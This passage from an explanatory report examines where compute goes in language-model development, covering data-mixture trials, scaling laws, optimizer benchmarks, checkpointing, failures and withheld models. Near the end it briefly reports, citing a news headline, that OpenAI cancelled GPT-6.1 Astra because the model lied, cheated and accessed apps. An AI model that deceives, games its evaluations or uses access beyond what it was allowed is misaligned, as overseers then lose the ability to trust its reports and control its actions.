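Skipping the search would probably waste more compute than the search uses. In the simulation, a billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture found through the shortcut needed a third as many steps to match the final performance of one trained on the natural proportions. But the natural proportions are a weak baseline, because an experienced developer would at least adjust the mixture by hand. In practice, a search probably saves something closer to the 27% that Ye and colleagues found relative to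 an existing default mixture.

### When the best mixture changes

One reason a small trial can lead to the wrong mixture is that the best mixture changes with model size. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-heavy text rises as models grow, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compared mixtures at 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. A mixture adjusted for that scale beat the one that was optimal for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. The paper's explanation is that different kinds of text compete for a model's limited capacity, and a larger model has more capacity to divide among them.

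The shift isn't always large enough to matter. *MergeMix* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture that was chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed a hand-tuned mixture at 16 billion parameters. But the larger model was only twice the size, and beating a hand-tuned mixture doesn't show that the transferred one was the best available.

Repetition can cause much larger errors. Good text is scarce, so long training runs repeat it. Research from 2023, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) builds on, found that up to about four passes do almost no harm and that the benefit of further passes shrinks until it disappears at around 40. A short trial ends before repetition hurts, so it overstates how useful scarce text will be in the final run.

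In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how far off such a trial can be. They mixed ordinary web pages with WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles containing only 117 million tokens, and judged the models by their error on more WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which repeated the articles about five times. When they trained the same model on a sixteenth as many tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText. That mixture works in the short run because the model goes through the articles only twice, but in the full run it would go through them 32 times.

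To correct this, Zhou and colleagues cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size as well, so that a given mixture repeats it as often in the short trial as in the full run. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted share of web pages was from the best share, with and without this correction. Where the team used several trial lengths, it extrapolated the trend to the full run.

| Trial lengths used | Tokens, as a share of the full run | Error without correction | Error with correction |
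|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 85 | 10 |
| Two | 19% | 9 | 10 |
| Three | 44% | 5 | 22 |
| Four | 94% | 1 | 11 |

Running the short trial without the correction clearly wastes compute, because the corrected trial takes no more compute and gives a far better answer. The advantage is smaller when compared with a developer who already knows to try two lengths, since that developer would get a similar result with about three times the compute. The shares in the table count only one run at each length. Zhou and colleagues compared many mixtures at each length, in steps of 5 percentage points, so a complete search takes several times more compute.

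The correction failed for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters, raising the error from 25 points to 55. A model that small does best when it sees WikiText about 24 times, and a sixteenth of the articles contains too little distinct text to learn from. The method may therefore not suit proxies as small as Olmo 3's. Olmo 3's limit on repetition is a cruder solution. It rules out extreme mixtures, but the proxies still don't show how much repetition would hurt within the limit.

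Later training can also change which mixture is best. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models pretrained on different amounts of music-related text had almost the same error on music after a training stage devoted to it. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining retained more of what they had learned about it. A second test gave every model the same total amount of music text. Moving more of that text into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) cites earlier evidence that good pretraining data can have benefits that appear only after post-training, but that a large fine-tuning set can erase them.

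A team that compares mixtures right after pretraining could thus reject the better one. To guard against this, it would have to put each candidate through the later stages too, which adds compute to every trial. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned the models from its full-length mid-training trials, but it scored the small pretraining proxies without fine-tuning them.

### Models beyond the tested sizes

The largest runs in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B, a small model by the standards of the leading companies, took about 1,500 times as much. Liu and colleagues tested RegMix on models with 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but only against mixtures that people had chosen. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically examined when results from proxies carry over to large models. Companies may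 have done larger comparisons privately.

A successful large model doesn't settle the question either, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. Olmo 3 32B performs well, but testing whether another pretraining mixture would have been better requires a second run of about a million GPU-hours.

In the WikiText experiments, the error of the uncorrected short trial grew from 25 points at 30 million parameters to 85 at 1.17 billion, so it could be at least as serious in larger models. With the correction, predictions generally improved as models grew. Zhou and colleagues expect this improvement to continue but lacked the compute to check. They also used only one or two scarce sources, whereas a real mixture has many, each repeating at its own rate.

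An approximate answer may often be good enough. Zhou and colleagues could not reliably distinguish 15% WikiText from 20% at 1.17 billion parameters, so a small error in the mixture makes little difference. A developer who wants more certainty has to run checks closer to the final model size, which takes much more compute. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one check at 10 billion parameters takes as much compute as a hundred at 1 billion. Even a large company can therefore test only a few of its researchers' proposed mixtures at anything near full scale.

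## Controlled experiments on architectures and training schedules

Developers also use small trials to choose an architecture or a training schedule, and here they have better tools for relating the trials to large runs. A model's error often falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training grow. A team can train one recipe at several small sizes, fit a scaling law to the errors and extend the curve to the size it wants. Trials at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the final run's compute add up to about 11% of it. Stopping at 1% would save most of that, but the team would have to extend the curve by a factor of a hundred instead of ten.

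To compare two recipes, the team fits a curve to each. If the gap between the curves stays the same across sizes, the better recipe will probably stay better at full size. If the gap narrows, the advantage may disappear before full size. But extending a curve doesn't help when the small trials share a flaw, and such a flaw misled much of the field between 2020 and 2022.

### How large a model should be

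A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they went on to build:

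error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not completely predictable. The second and third terms are the error added by limited model size and by a limited number of training tokens, respectively.

Compute is about 6 × N × D, so for a fixed amount C, a larger model leaves fewer tokens. Replacing D with C ÷ 6N and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest error:

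αA ÷ Nᵅ = βB ÷ Dᵝ

The best N therefore grows as C to the power β ÷ (α + β), and the best D as C to the power α ÷ (α + β). In practice α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out, so both powers are close to 0.5 and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at about 20. A developer with 100 times the compute should train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as many tokens.

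In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
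| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the 2020 result partly to the learning rate. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run (the warmup) and then lower it until the end. The error drops noticeably as the rate falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated errors measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. But 20 billion tokens into a schedule of 130 billion, the learning rate is still high, so the error is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. This made short training look less useful than it is. The distortion was strongest at small compute budgets, where it favored small models trained for longer, and it faded at larger budgets as runs approached the end of the schedule. The best model size therefore seemed to grow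 faster with compute than it does.

The 2022 study avoided this by matching each schedule to the length of its run. Model size also mattered, since many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those in the 2022 study had more than 500 million. Porian and colleagues later repeated the 2020 training under several schedules, in runs that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses in place of the unpublished originals. They attributed the difference between the two studies' results to a warmup that was too long for small models and to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted compute and tuned their settings. They found that the later decay of the learning rate was not essential.

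To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also did better than MT-NLG on most shared benchmarks, although MT-NLG had used about 1.5 times as much compute by the rule of thumb. A better set of small trials would have improved final runs that had used a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the change to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data, together with the earlier adoption of the transformer, accounts for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining between 2017 and 2023.

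Chinchilla confirmed that Gopher should have been smaller and trained on more data, but it did not establish the exact optimum. Hoffmann and colleagues analyzed their small runs in three ways, which put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained only a 70-billion-parameter model with that much compute. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to a developer who wants the lowest error for a given amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A smaller model takes less compute to run for users, so many developers deliberately train one for longer. Olmo 3 32B, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

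### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A scaling law predicts how well a large model will perform if its settings are right. The most important setting is the learning rate, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. For an image classifier in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as its layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide.

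The reason is that each unit in a wider layer sums more numbers. A training step changes the weights in line with their inputs, so the changes add up instead of canceling out, and their total grows with the width. As a result, the output scores in a standard language model soon become too large. The word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual tokens, change at the same pace whatever the width. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would keep the scores from growing too large but leave the embeddings almost untrained.

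Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, solves this by giving each kind of layer its own rule. With the Adam optimizer, for example, the learning rate for the inner layers is inversely proportional to their width, while the rate for the embeddings stays the same. All parts of the network then learn at a similar pace at any width. The best overall learning rate stays nearly constant, so a developer can search for it on a small model and use it for the large one.

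The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The team tuned its settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model took. The large model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. Some of the improvement may have other causes. By mistake, the new model and the baseline retrained for comparison represented word order differently. The team also trained the new model at higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging.

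In a test on BERT, an older kind of language model, the team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training each one for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The search took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once, whereas trying the same combinations on BERT-large would have taken 256 full runs. The chosen settings also gave BERT-large a lower error than the published settings did.

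The method doesn't work well for settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The theory covers changes in width, but the evidence for depth, batch size and training length is only experimental. New optimizers can also need new rules. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that one earlier rule for depth failed to keep the best learning rate constant with a mix of AdamW and Muon, two optimizers discussed below, and proposes a rule that does. A developer who changes the optimizer or the kind of network therefore has to check that the transfer still works. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes such a check for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. The check used small runs with batches of 0.5 million tokens, while the later experiments used batches of 8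 to 32 million.

### Branching several runs from one

The usual schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve to a minimum at a training length fixed in advance. To measure a model's performance at four different lengths, a team has to train it four times. *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small language models, introduced a schedule that avoids this. After the warmup, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, then falls quickly at the end. The team can save the model at any point in the constant phase and start the final decay from there.

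Suppose a team wants results at 100, 200, 400 and 800 billion tokens, with the learning rate decaying over the last 20% of each run. Separate runs would take 1,500 billion tokens. With branching, the team trains one model at a constant learning rate for 640 billion tokens and adds four decays, of 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion. The total is 940 billion tokens, 37% fewer than with separate runs.

Branching saves more compute when the choice affects only the end of training. To compare ten data mixtures for the final phase of the 800-billion-token run, the team would need 640 billion tokens for the shared part and 160 billion for each mixture, or 2,240 billion instead of 8,000 billion. Branching saves nothing when the team compares architectures, because different networks have no earlier training in common.

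Holding the learning rate constant and then decaying it seems to work as well as a cosine schedule, or nearly so. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a constant rate with a decay over the last 20% of training almost exactly matched the best cosine schedule. In a run of 20 billion tokens, even a decay over the last 5% came close. According to *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), developers typically use 10% to 20%.

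A team could save still more compute by skipping the decay and comparing models in the constant phase. This is mostly safe when choosing the length of the warmup. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports that, in tests with a model of 100 million parameters, the decay rarely changed the ranking of warmup lengths, and favored a longer warmup when it did. Skipping the decay isn't safe when comparing optimizers, because their rankings can reverse during it.

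### Ten optimizers with equal tuning

That finding about reversals comes from the optimizer comparison listed on Marin's report pages. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, even though many papers present alternatives as 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these alternatives with AdamW. Some, such as Lion and Mars, adjust each weight separately, as AdamW does. Others, including Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion, treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and transform the whole update at once.

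The team suspected that earlier papers had tuned their own optimizers carefully but not AdamW. It found that tuning only the learning rate could make a widely copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. Many of the reported gains were about that size. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

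Wen and colleagues therefore tuned every optimizer in the same way, in three phases. They began with six combinations of model size and training length, with models of up to about half a billion parameters. For each combination, they tried every value of one setting while holding the rest fixed, kept any change that lowered the error by more than 0.003, and repeated this for all settings until no change lowered it by that much. For six further combinations, they tuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. Finally, they fitted formulas to the best values of those settings to predict the best settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they did a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave an error within 0.003 of the lowest found.

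The team measured each optimizer's speed by the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same error. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best ones were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speed advantage no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon. The team extended the curves and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

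The best optimizer also depended on the length of training. Muon was the fastest at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that benchmark used much smaller batches. Its most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Careful comparisons can disagree when they use different hardware and batch sizes.

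*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the shrinking advantage is not inevitable. It adds a step called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With Hyperball, Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training. The best learning rate also varied less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 across widths and depths instead of 2 to 4. At 8 billion parameters, the final error was 0.04 lower than with AdamW. A developer who had abandoned Muon because of the forecast for 7 billion parameters would have missed this gain. However, the team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so the comparison lacks the equal tuning that made the 2025 study convincing.

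Token counts also leave out how long each step takes. For models that generate images or video, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its advantage per step from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but that its slower steps canceled some or all of that advantage when training time was equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark of small models, Muon had the lower error in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language with equal training time. Muon's calculations took over half of the training time. The benchmark used a basic implementation on a single chip, and the 2025 study cites evidence that better code can reduce the overhead to under 10%. An optimizer can therefore save FLOP but use more GPU-hours, at least until engineers improve its code.

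### Could small runs have found the largest advances?

The optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested bring modest gains. It could matter more whether researchers can find the rare, very large advances without large runs. If those advances show their value only at large scale, AI systems that do research would soon run short of compute, however many ideas they had. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how Josephson's team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, tried to answer this question.

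*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, which bring similar gains at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring little or no gain at small scale but a large gain at large scale. It measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. Sanderson and colleagues estimated gains from published results, then measured some of them in models with about 50 and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps.

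| Advance | What it does | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens of a text in parallel | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Uses part of the network for each token | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
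| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when generating text | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Represent the order of tokens | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps values in a steady range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces memory traffic on the chip | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | – | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

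Josephson concludes that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. The experiments don't support a claim this strong. The team couldn't test the transformer or mixture of experts, which have the largest gains in the table. It judged multi-query attention by its effect on training error, although the method is meant to make text generation faster. The combined gain from the three independent advances roughly halved when the model doubled in size, so these advances may depend on scale too. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both sparse attention and multi-query attention reached a lower error than the baseline, which by the paper's definition means a gain of more than 1.

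The published estimate for the transformer even supports the opposite conclusion. It comes from translation models that took at most 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about 1/46,000 of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. A comment on a repost of Josephson's article raises this objection and notes that researchers first found mixture of experts and multi-query attention at a similarly small scale. The commenter argues that gains can grow with scale and still be predictable from small runs. A researcher can calculate the memory savings from multi-query attention, for example, without training anything.

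Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, similarly objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that even a "small" experiment at a leading company may now occupy dozens or hundreds of the best chips. Another comment on the repost suggests that if most advances help more at larger scale, research may have kept up its pace only because compute kept growing. Research would then slow down if compute stopped growing, even if small runs were enough to discover every advance.

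A broader sample also supports the view that many discoveries take little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A quarter took almost none, mostly because they perform the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their developers didn't have to train a model to show that the results were the same. Among the rest, however, the compute per innovation rose about 2.5-fold each year.

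Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out the failed trials before them and many of the larger tests that came later. His figures are therefore a better guide to the compute needed to find an idea than to the compute needed to establish that it belongs in a frontier model. The transformer paper's experiments took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, but researchers needed years of larger runs to learn how well a transformer with 100 billion parameters would work.

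### Why some large trials remain necessary

Extrapolating a curve becomes less reliable the further it is extended. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions worsened as the compute gap widened between the fitted runs and the predicted ones. The largest runs in the 2025 optimizer study took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/700 of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Across a gap that large, a small error in the slope of either curve can reverse a predicted difference of a few percent.

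Some settings help in one experiment and hurt in another. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent run about a hundred experiments on an image classifier. Blending pairs of training images reduced accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in a model with 5.8 million parameters but increased it by 0.77 points in one with 22 million. The effects of two other settings reversed too. The researchers had also switched from a dataset with 10 classes to one with 100, so model size may not be the cause. But real projects often change model size and data together too. The agent didn't recheck its old settings until a person told it to.

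Other problems, such as the instability of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, show no signs in smaller runs. A scaling law fitted to successful runs cannot predict when a run will fail.

Large-scale checks take too much compute to run on every idea. Suppose small trials suggest that a change will cut the compute of the final run by 10%, and a larger check would take 5% of that run's compute. If the team would otherwise keep its old recipe, the expected saving on that run covers the check only if the change has at least an even chance of working. The check is more worthwhile if the savings carry over to later models, but ten such checks would still take half as much compute as the final run. This is why some models of research progress include only near-frontier experiments, those large enough for their results to hold for the largest current AI models.

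A team can do fewer large checks by testing several changes in one run, but if the run goes badly, the team has to find out which change caused the problem, and that may take more runs of the same size. If more researchers propose more changes, the team may have to combine more of them in each large run, which makes a bad result harder to trace.

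## Operating records: failed runs, idle chips and unreleased models

Large training runs also lose compute in unplanned ways. Chips break, run slowly or wait for data, and sometimes the finished model is not released. Some developers publish logs that show the size of these losses.

The best-known log comes from the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on up to 16,384 chips. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of them had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Only three stops required significant manual work, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

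One broken chip can stop all the others because the chips must combine their results after every batch before any of them can continue. The job then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, and repeats the work done since then.

### How often to save

An unexpected stop every 3.1 hours makes the timing of checkpoints important. Frequent saving takes time away from training, but infrequent saving means repeating more work after each failure. If a save takes time s, the interval between saves is T and the average time between failures is M, the share of time lost is roughly

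loss = s ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway through an interval. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2 × s × M)

With a save time of one minute and 186 minutes between failures, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. The loss is then about 10%, half from saving and half from repeated work. Restarts of ten minutes each would add another 5%.

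Meta's figure of more than 90% also has to account for restarts, so its saves probably paused training for well under a minute. At the best interval between saves, the loss is proportional to the square root of the pause, so cutting the pause from 60 seconds to 5 would reduce the loss from 10% to 3%.

*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) applied the formula to the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 480 chips. A save took about 18 seconds and the job ran for an average of 56 hours between failures, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes, with a loss of 1.3% of training time. But the team saved every 133.5 minutes during pretraining, which raised the loss to 2.2%. Recovery took more time than this. Each stop destroyed an average of 59 minutes of work, and reloading the model and data took another 33 minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software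 retried automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand.

### From 10,000 chips to 100,000

Larger companies have reduced these losses considerably. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips. Their system keeps backup copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines, so it can save after every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. A failure therefore destroys very little work. Spare machines are ready to take over, and the system removes a whole group of suspect machines rather than wait for engineers to find the faulty one.

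*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta achieved 95% to 97% on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming its servers had eight chips each.

At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. Their solution is to divide the chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model, and restart only the group with the fault. All training stops for about 3 minutes, then 11 groups continue for the 7 minutes that the twelfth still needs:

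(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The size of the improvement depends on the failure rate, which is uncertain. At the rate Meta measured on 32,000 chips, a job on 100,000 chips would fail only about every 50 minutes. Lablup cites another estimate of every 30 minutes. Applying the same calculation to all three gives the following shares of effective training time. The calculation leaves out work repeated since the last checkpoint, so it overstates the share for the system that restarts everything.

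| Time between failures | Whole job restarts | Only the affected group restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

Research on reliability is short of compute too. Salpekar and colleagues could run their full-scale experiment only once, and briefly, so they tested the effect on model quality with 256 chips. To find software problems earlier, they simulated a 100,000-chip job on ordinary processors. The simulation showed that one coordination step would take 9 seconds, which engineers cut to 0.7 seconds before the real chips were available. Small tests on real hardware can miss such problems. In the Solar Open project, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 servers but not with two to four.

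Hardware failures cause losses mainly in final runs and the largest experiments. At Meta's rate, a trial on eight chips for a day and a half has about a 0.3% chance of an interruption, while a job on 32,000 chips would average nine a day.

### Slow runs

Effective training time counts an hour as useful even if the chips are running slowly. Because the chips work in lockstep, one slow chip delays the rest, often without an error message. Lablup cites a study of jobs with 512 to 1,024 chips in which 59% of jobs had a slow component and were delayed by an average of 35%. Another study found that slow parts of jobs wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, mostly because work was divided unevenly rather than because hardware was faulty. These losses exceed the 3% to 5% that ByteDance and Meta still lose to interruptions. Interruptions and slowdowns together presumably explain why pretraining Olmo 3 32B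 took about a third more GPU-hours than it would have at full speed.

### Waiting for text in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, chips can be idle even when nothing is wrong. The Olmo 3 team used some chips as generators, which run the model to write answers, and others as trainers, which update the weights. Morrison and colleagues report that writing the answers took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step, so the trainers were idle about 75% of the time.

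In the final run of Olmo 3 32B Think, the trainers used 27,400 GPU-hours and the generators 68,500. The trainers were idle for about 75% of their GPU-hours, or 20,500, which is 21% of the total for this stage. Less of the electricity was wasted, because waiting chips draw less power. The trainers accounted for 29% of the GPU-hours but only 12% of the energy. Including trials, trainers used 503,000 GPU-hours across the Olmo 3 project. If they waited as much throughout, they were idle for about 377,000 GPU-hours, more than a third of the number used to pretrain the 32B model.

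The generators would have wasted time too if the team had used static batching, in which they start a batch of answers together and wait for the longest to finish. Ettinger and colleagues calculated the possible waste from the length of the answers, which averaged 14,628 tokens with a maximum of about 32,000:

(32,000 − 14,628) ÷ 32,000 = 54%

This is a calculated upper limit that assumes every batch contains an answer of the maximum length. Under the same assumption, static batching would have raised the generators' total from 68,500 to about 150,000 GPU-hours. The team avoided this waste through continuous batching, which starts a new answer as soon as another finishes.

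Generators can also lose time whenever the trainers produce new weights. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes avoiding this by loading the new weights while answers are still being written. Several versions of the model may then write parts of the same answer, so the trainers learn partly from text that the current version might not have produced. Developers have to balance the time saved against this mismatch.

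Adding chips doesn't eliminate the wait for the longest answers, because a model writes each answer one token at a time. *RLinf* (2025) describes a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 chips in which fewer than 5% of the answers delayed the whole batch. More chips would only have increased the idle time. Morrison and colleagues likewise found that extra generators didn't fully remove this delay.

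### Models trained and then withheld

A run can avoid all these problems and still produce a model that the developer decides not to release. Meta presented Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 as the largest of its new models, but released only the smaller ones, Scout and Maverick. By May, the company had reportedly postponed Behemoth from June to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Analytics India Magazine, citing The New York Times, reported that Meta had finished training the model but delayed it over poor internal performance. Teams stopped testing it after the company announced a new superintelligence lab.

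Meta has not published the cost, but outsiders can estimate it from what Meta disclosed. Pretraining ran on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion FLOP per second each, and the Llama 4 data mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, with 288 billion parameters processing each one, the rule of thumb gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have taken about 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days on 32,000 chips without interruptions. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $74 million, not counting the experiments before it. A commenter on the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimated a similar amount of compute, about 1.3 times that of the largest Llama 3.

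Some of this compute contributed to released models, because Meta had already used Behemoth to train Scout and Maverick, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Meta also claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but some employees reportedly doubted that it improved enough on earlier models to justify a release. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data* calls Behemoth an "epic fail". That may be a fair description of the product, but it leaves out Behemoth's use in training Scout and Maverick.

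The 32,000-chip job that Salpekar and colleagues describe may well have been Behemoth. They don't name the model, but it was a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, which matches Behemoth's reported size. If so, the hardware was working well, and better engineering could have saved only a few percent of a run whose main product was never released.

Developers also train some large models only to help build other models. For Llama 3, Meta branched off the main pretraining run and trained on another trillion tokens, mostly code, to make a coding specialist. The specialist helped to produce and select training examples for the released models. Its training counts as development compute, even though the model served its intended purpose.

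Less is known about how much compute went into GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and the new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The short gap suggests that OpenAI may have continued training an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. In that case, the cancellation affected only the compute used for the later stages. OpenAI has not said how it trained the model or whether it reused any of the work, so even a rough estimate like the one for Behemoth isn't possible.

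### Faults and experiments in the same records

Engineering can remove much of the time lost to saving checkpoints, restarts and static batching, and some of the idle time in reinforcement learning. It is harder to say how much of the remaining compute was wasted, because developers often record faults and deliberate experiments together.

Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months of ByteDance's records, of which 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Over ten days, restarts split one job on 1,000 chips into 28 separate runs. Engineers sometimes moved a job back several steps to check that new code gave exactly the same results as the old. In a log, this repeated work can look much like the repetition after a crash.

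The deliberate restarts often saved far more time than they took. In two large ByteDance jobs, engineers kept improving the code during training and raised utilization to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level. By comparison, a job that already trains 97% of the time could gain only about 3% from perfect reliability. The changes also caused faults. In the job with the larger improvement, the team resolved 14 of 125 incidents by going back to earlier code. Those failures were part of the search for faster code, though they also appear as technical faults.

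The Solar Open figures are similarly ambiguous, since operators deliberately timed some stops to come shortly after a save. Morrison and colleagues don't list Olmo 3's failures separately, but failures probably don't explain why development takes most of the compute. Even if crashes and idle chips took up a fifth of Olmo 3's development GPU-hours and none of those in its final runs, removing them would lower development's share only from 82% to 79%.

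## Measurements of efficiency gains and whether they compound

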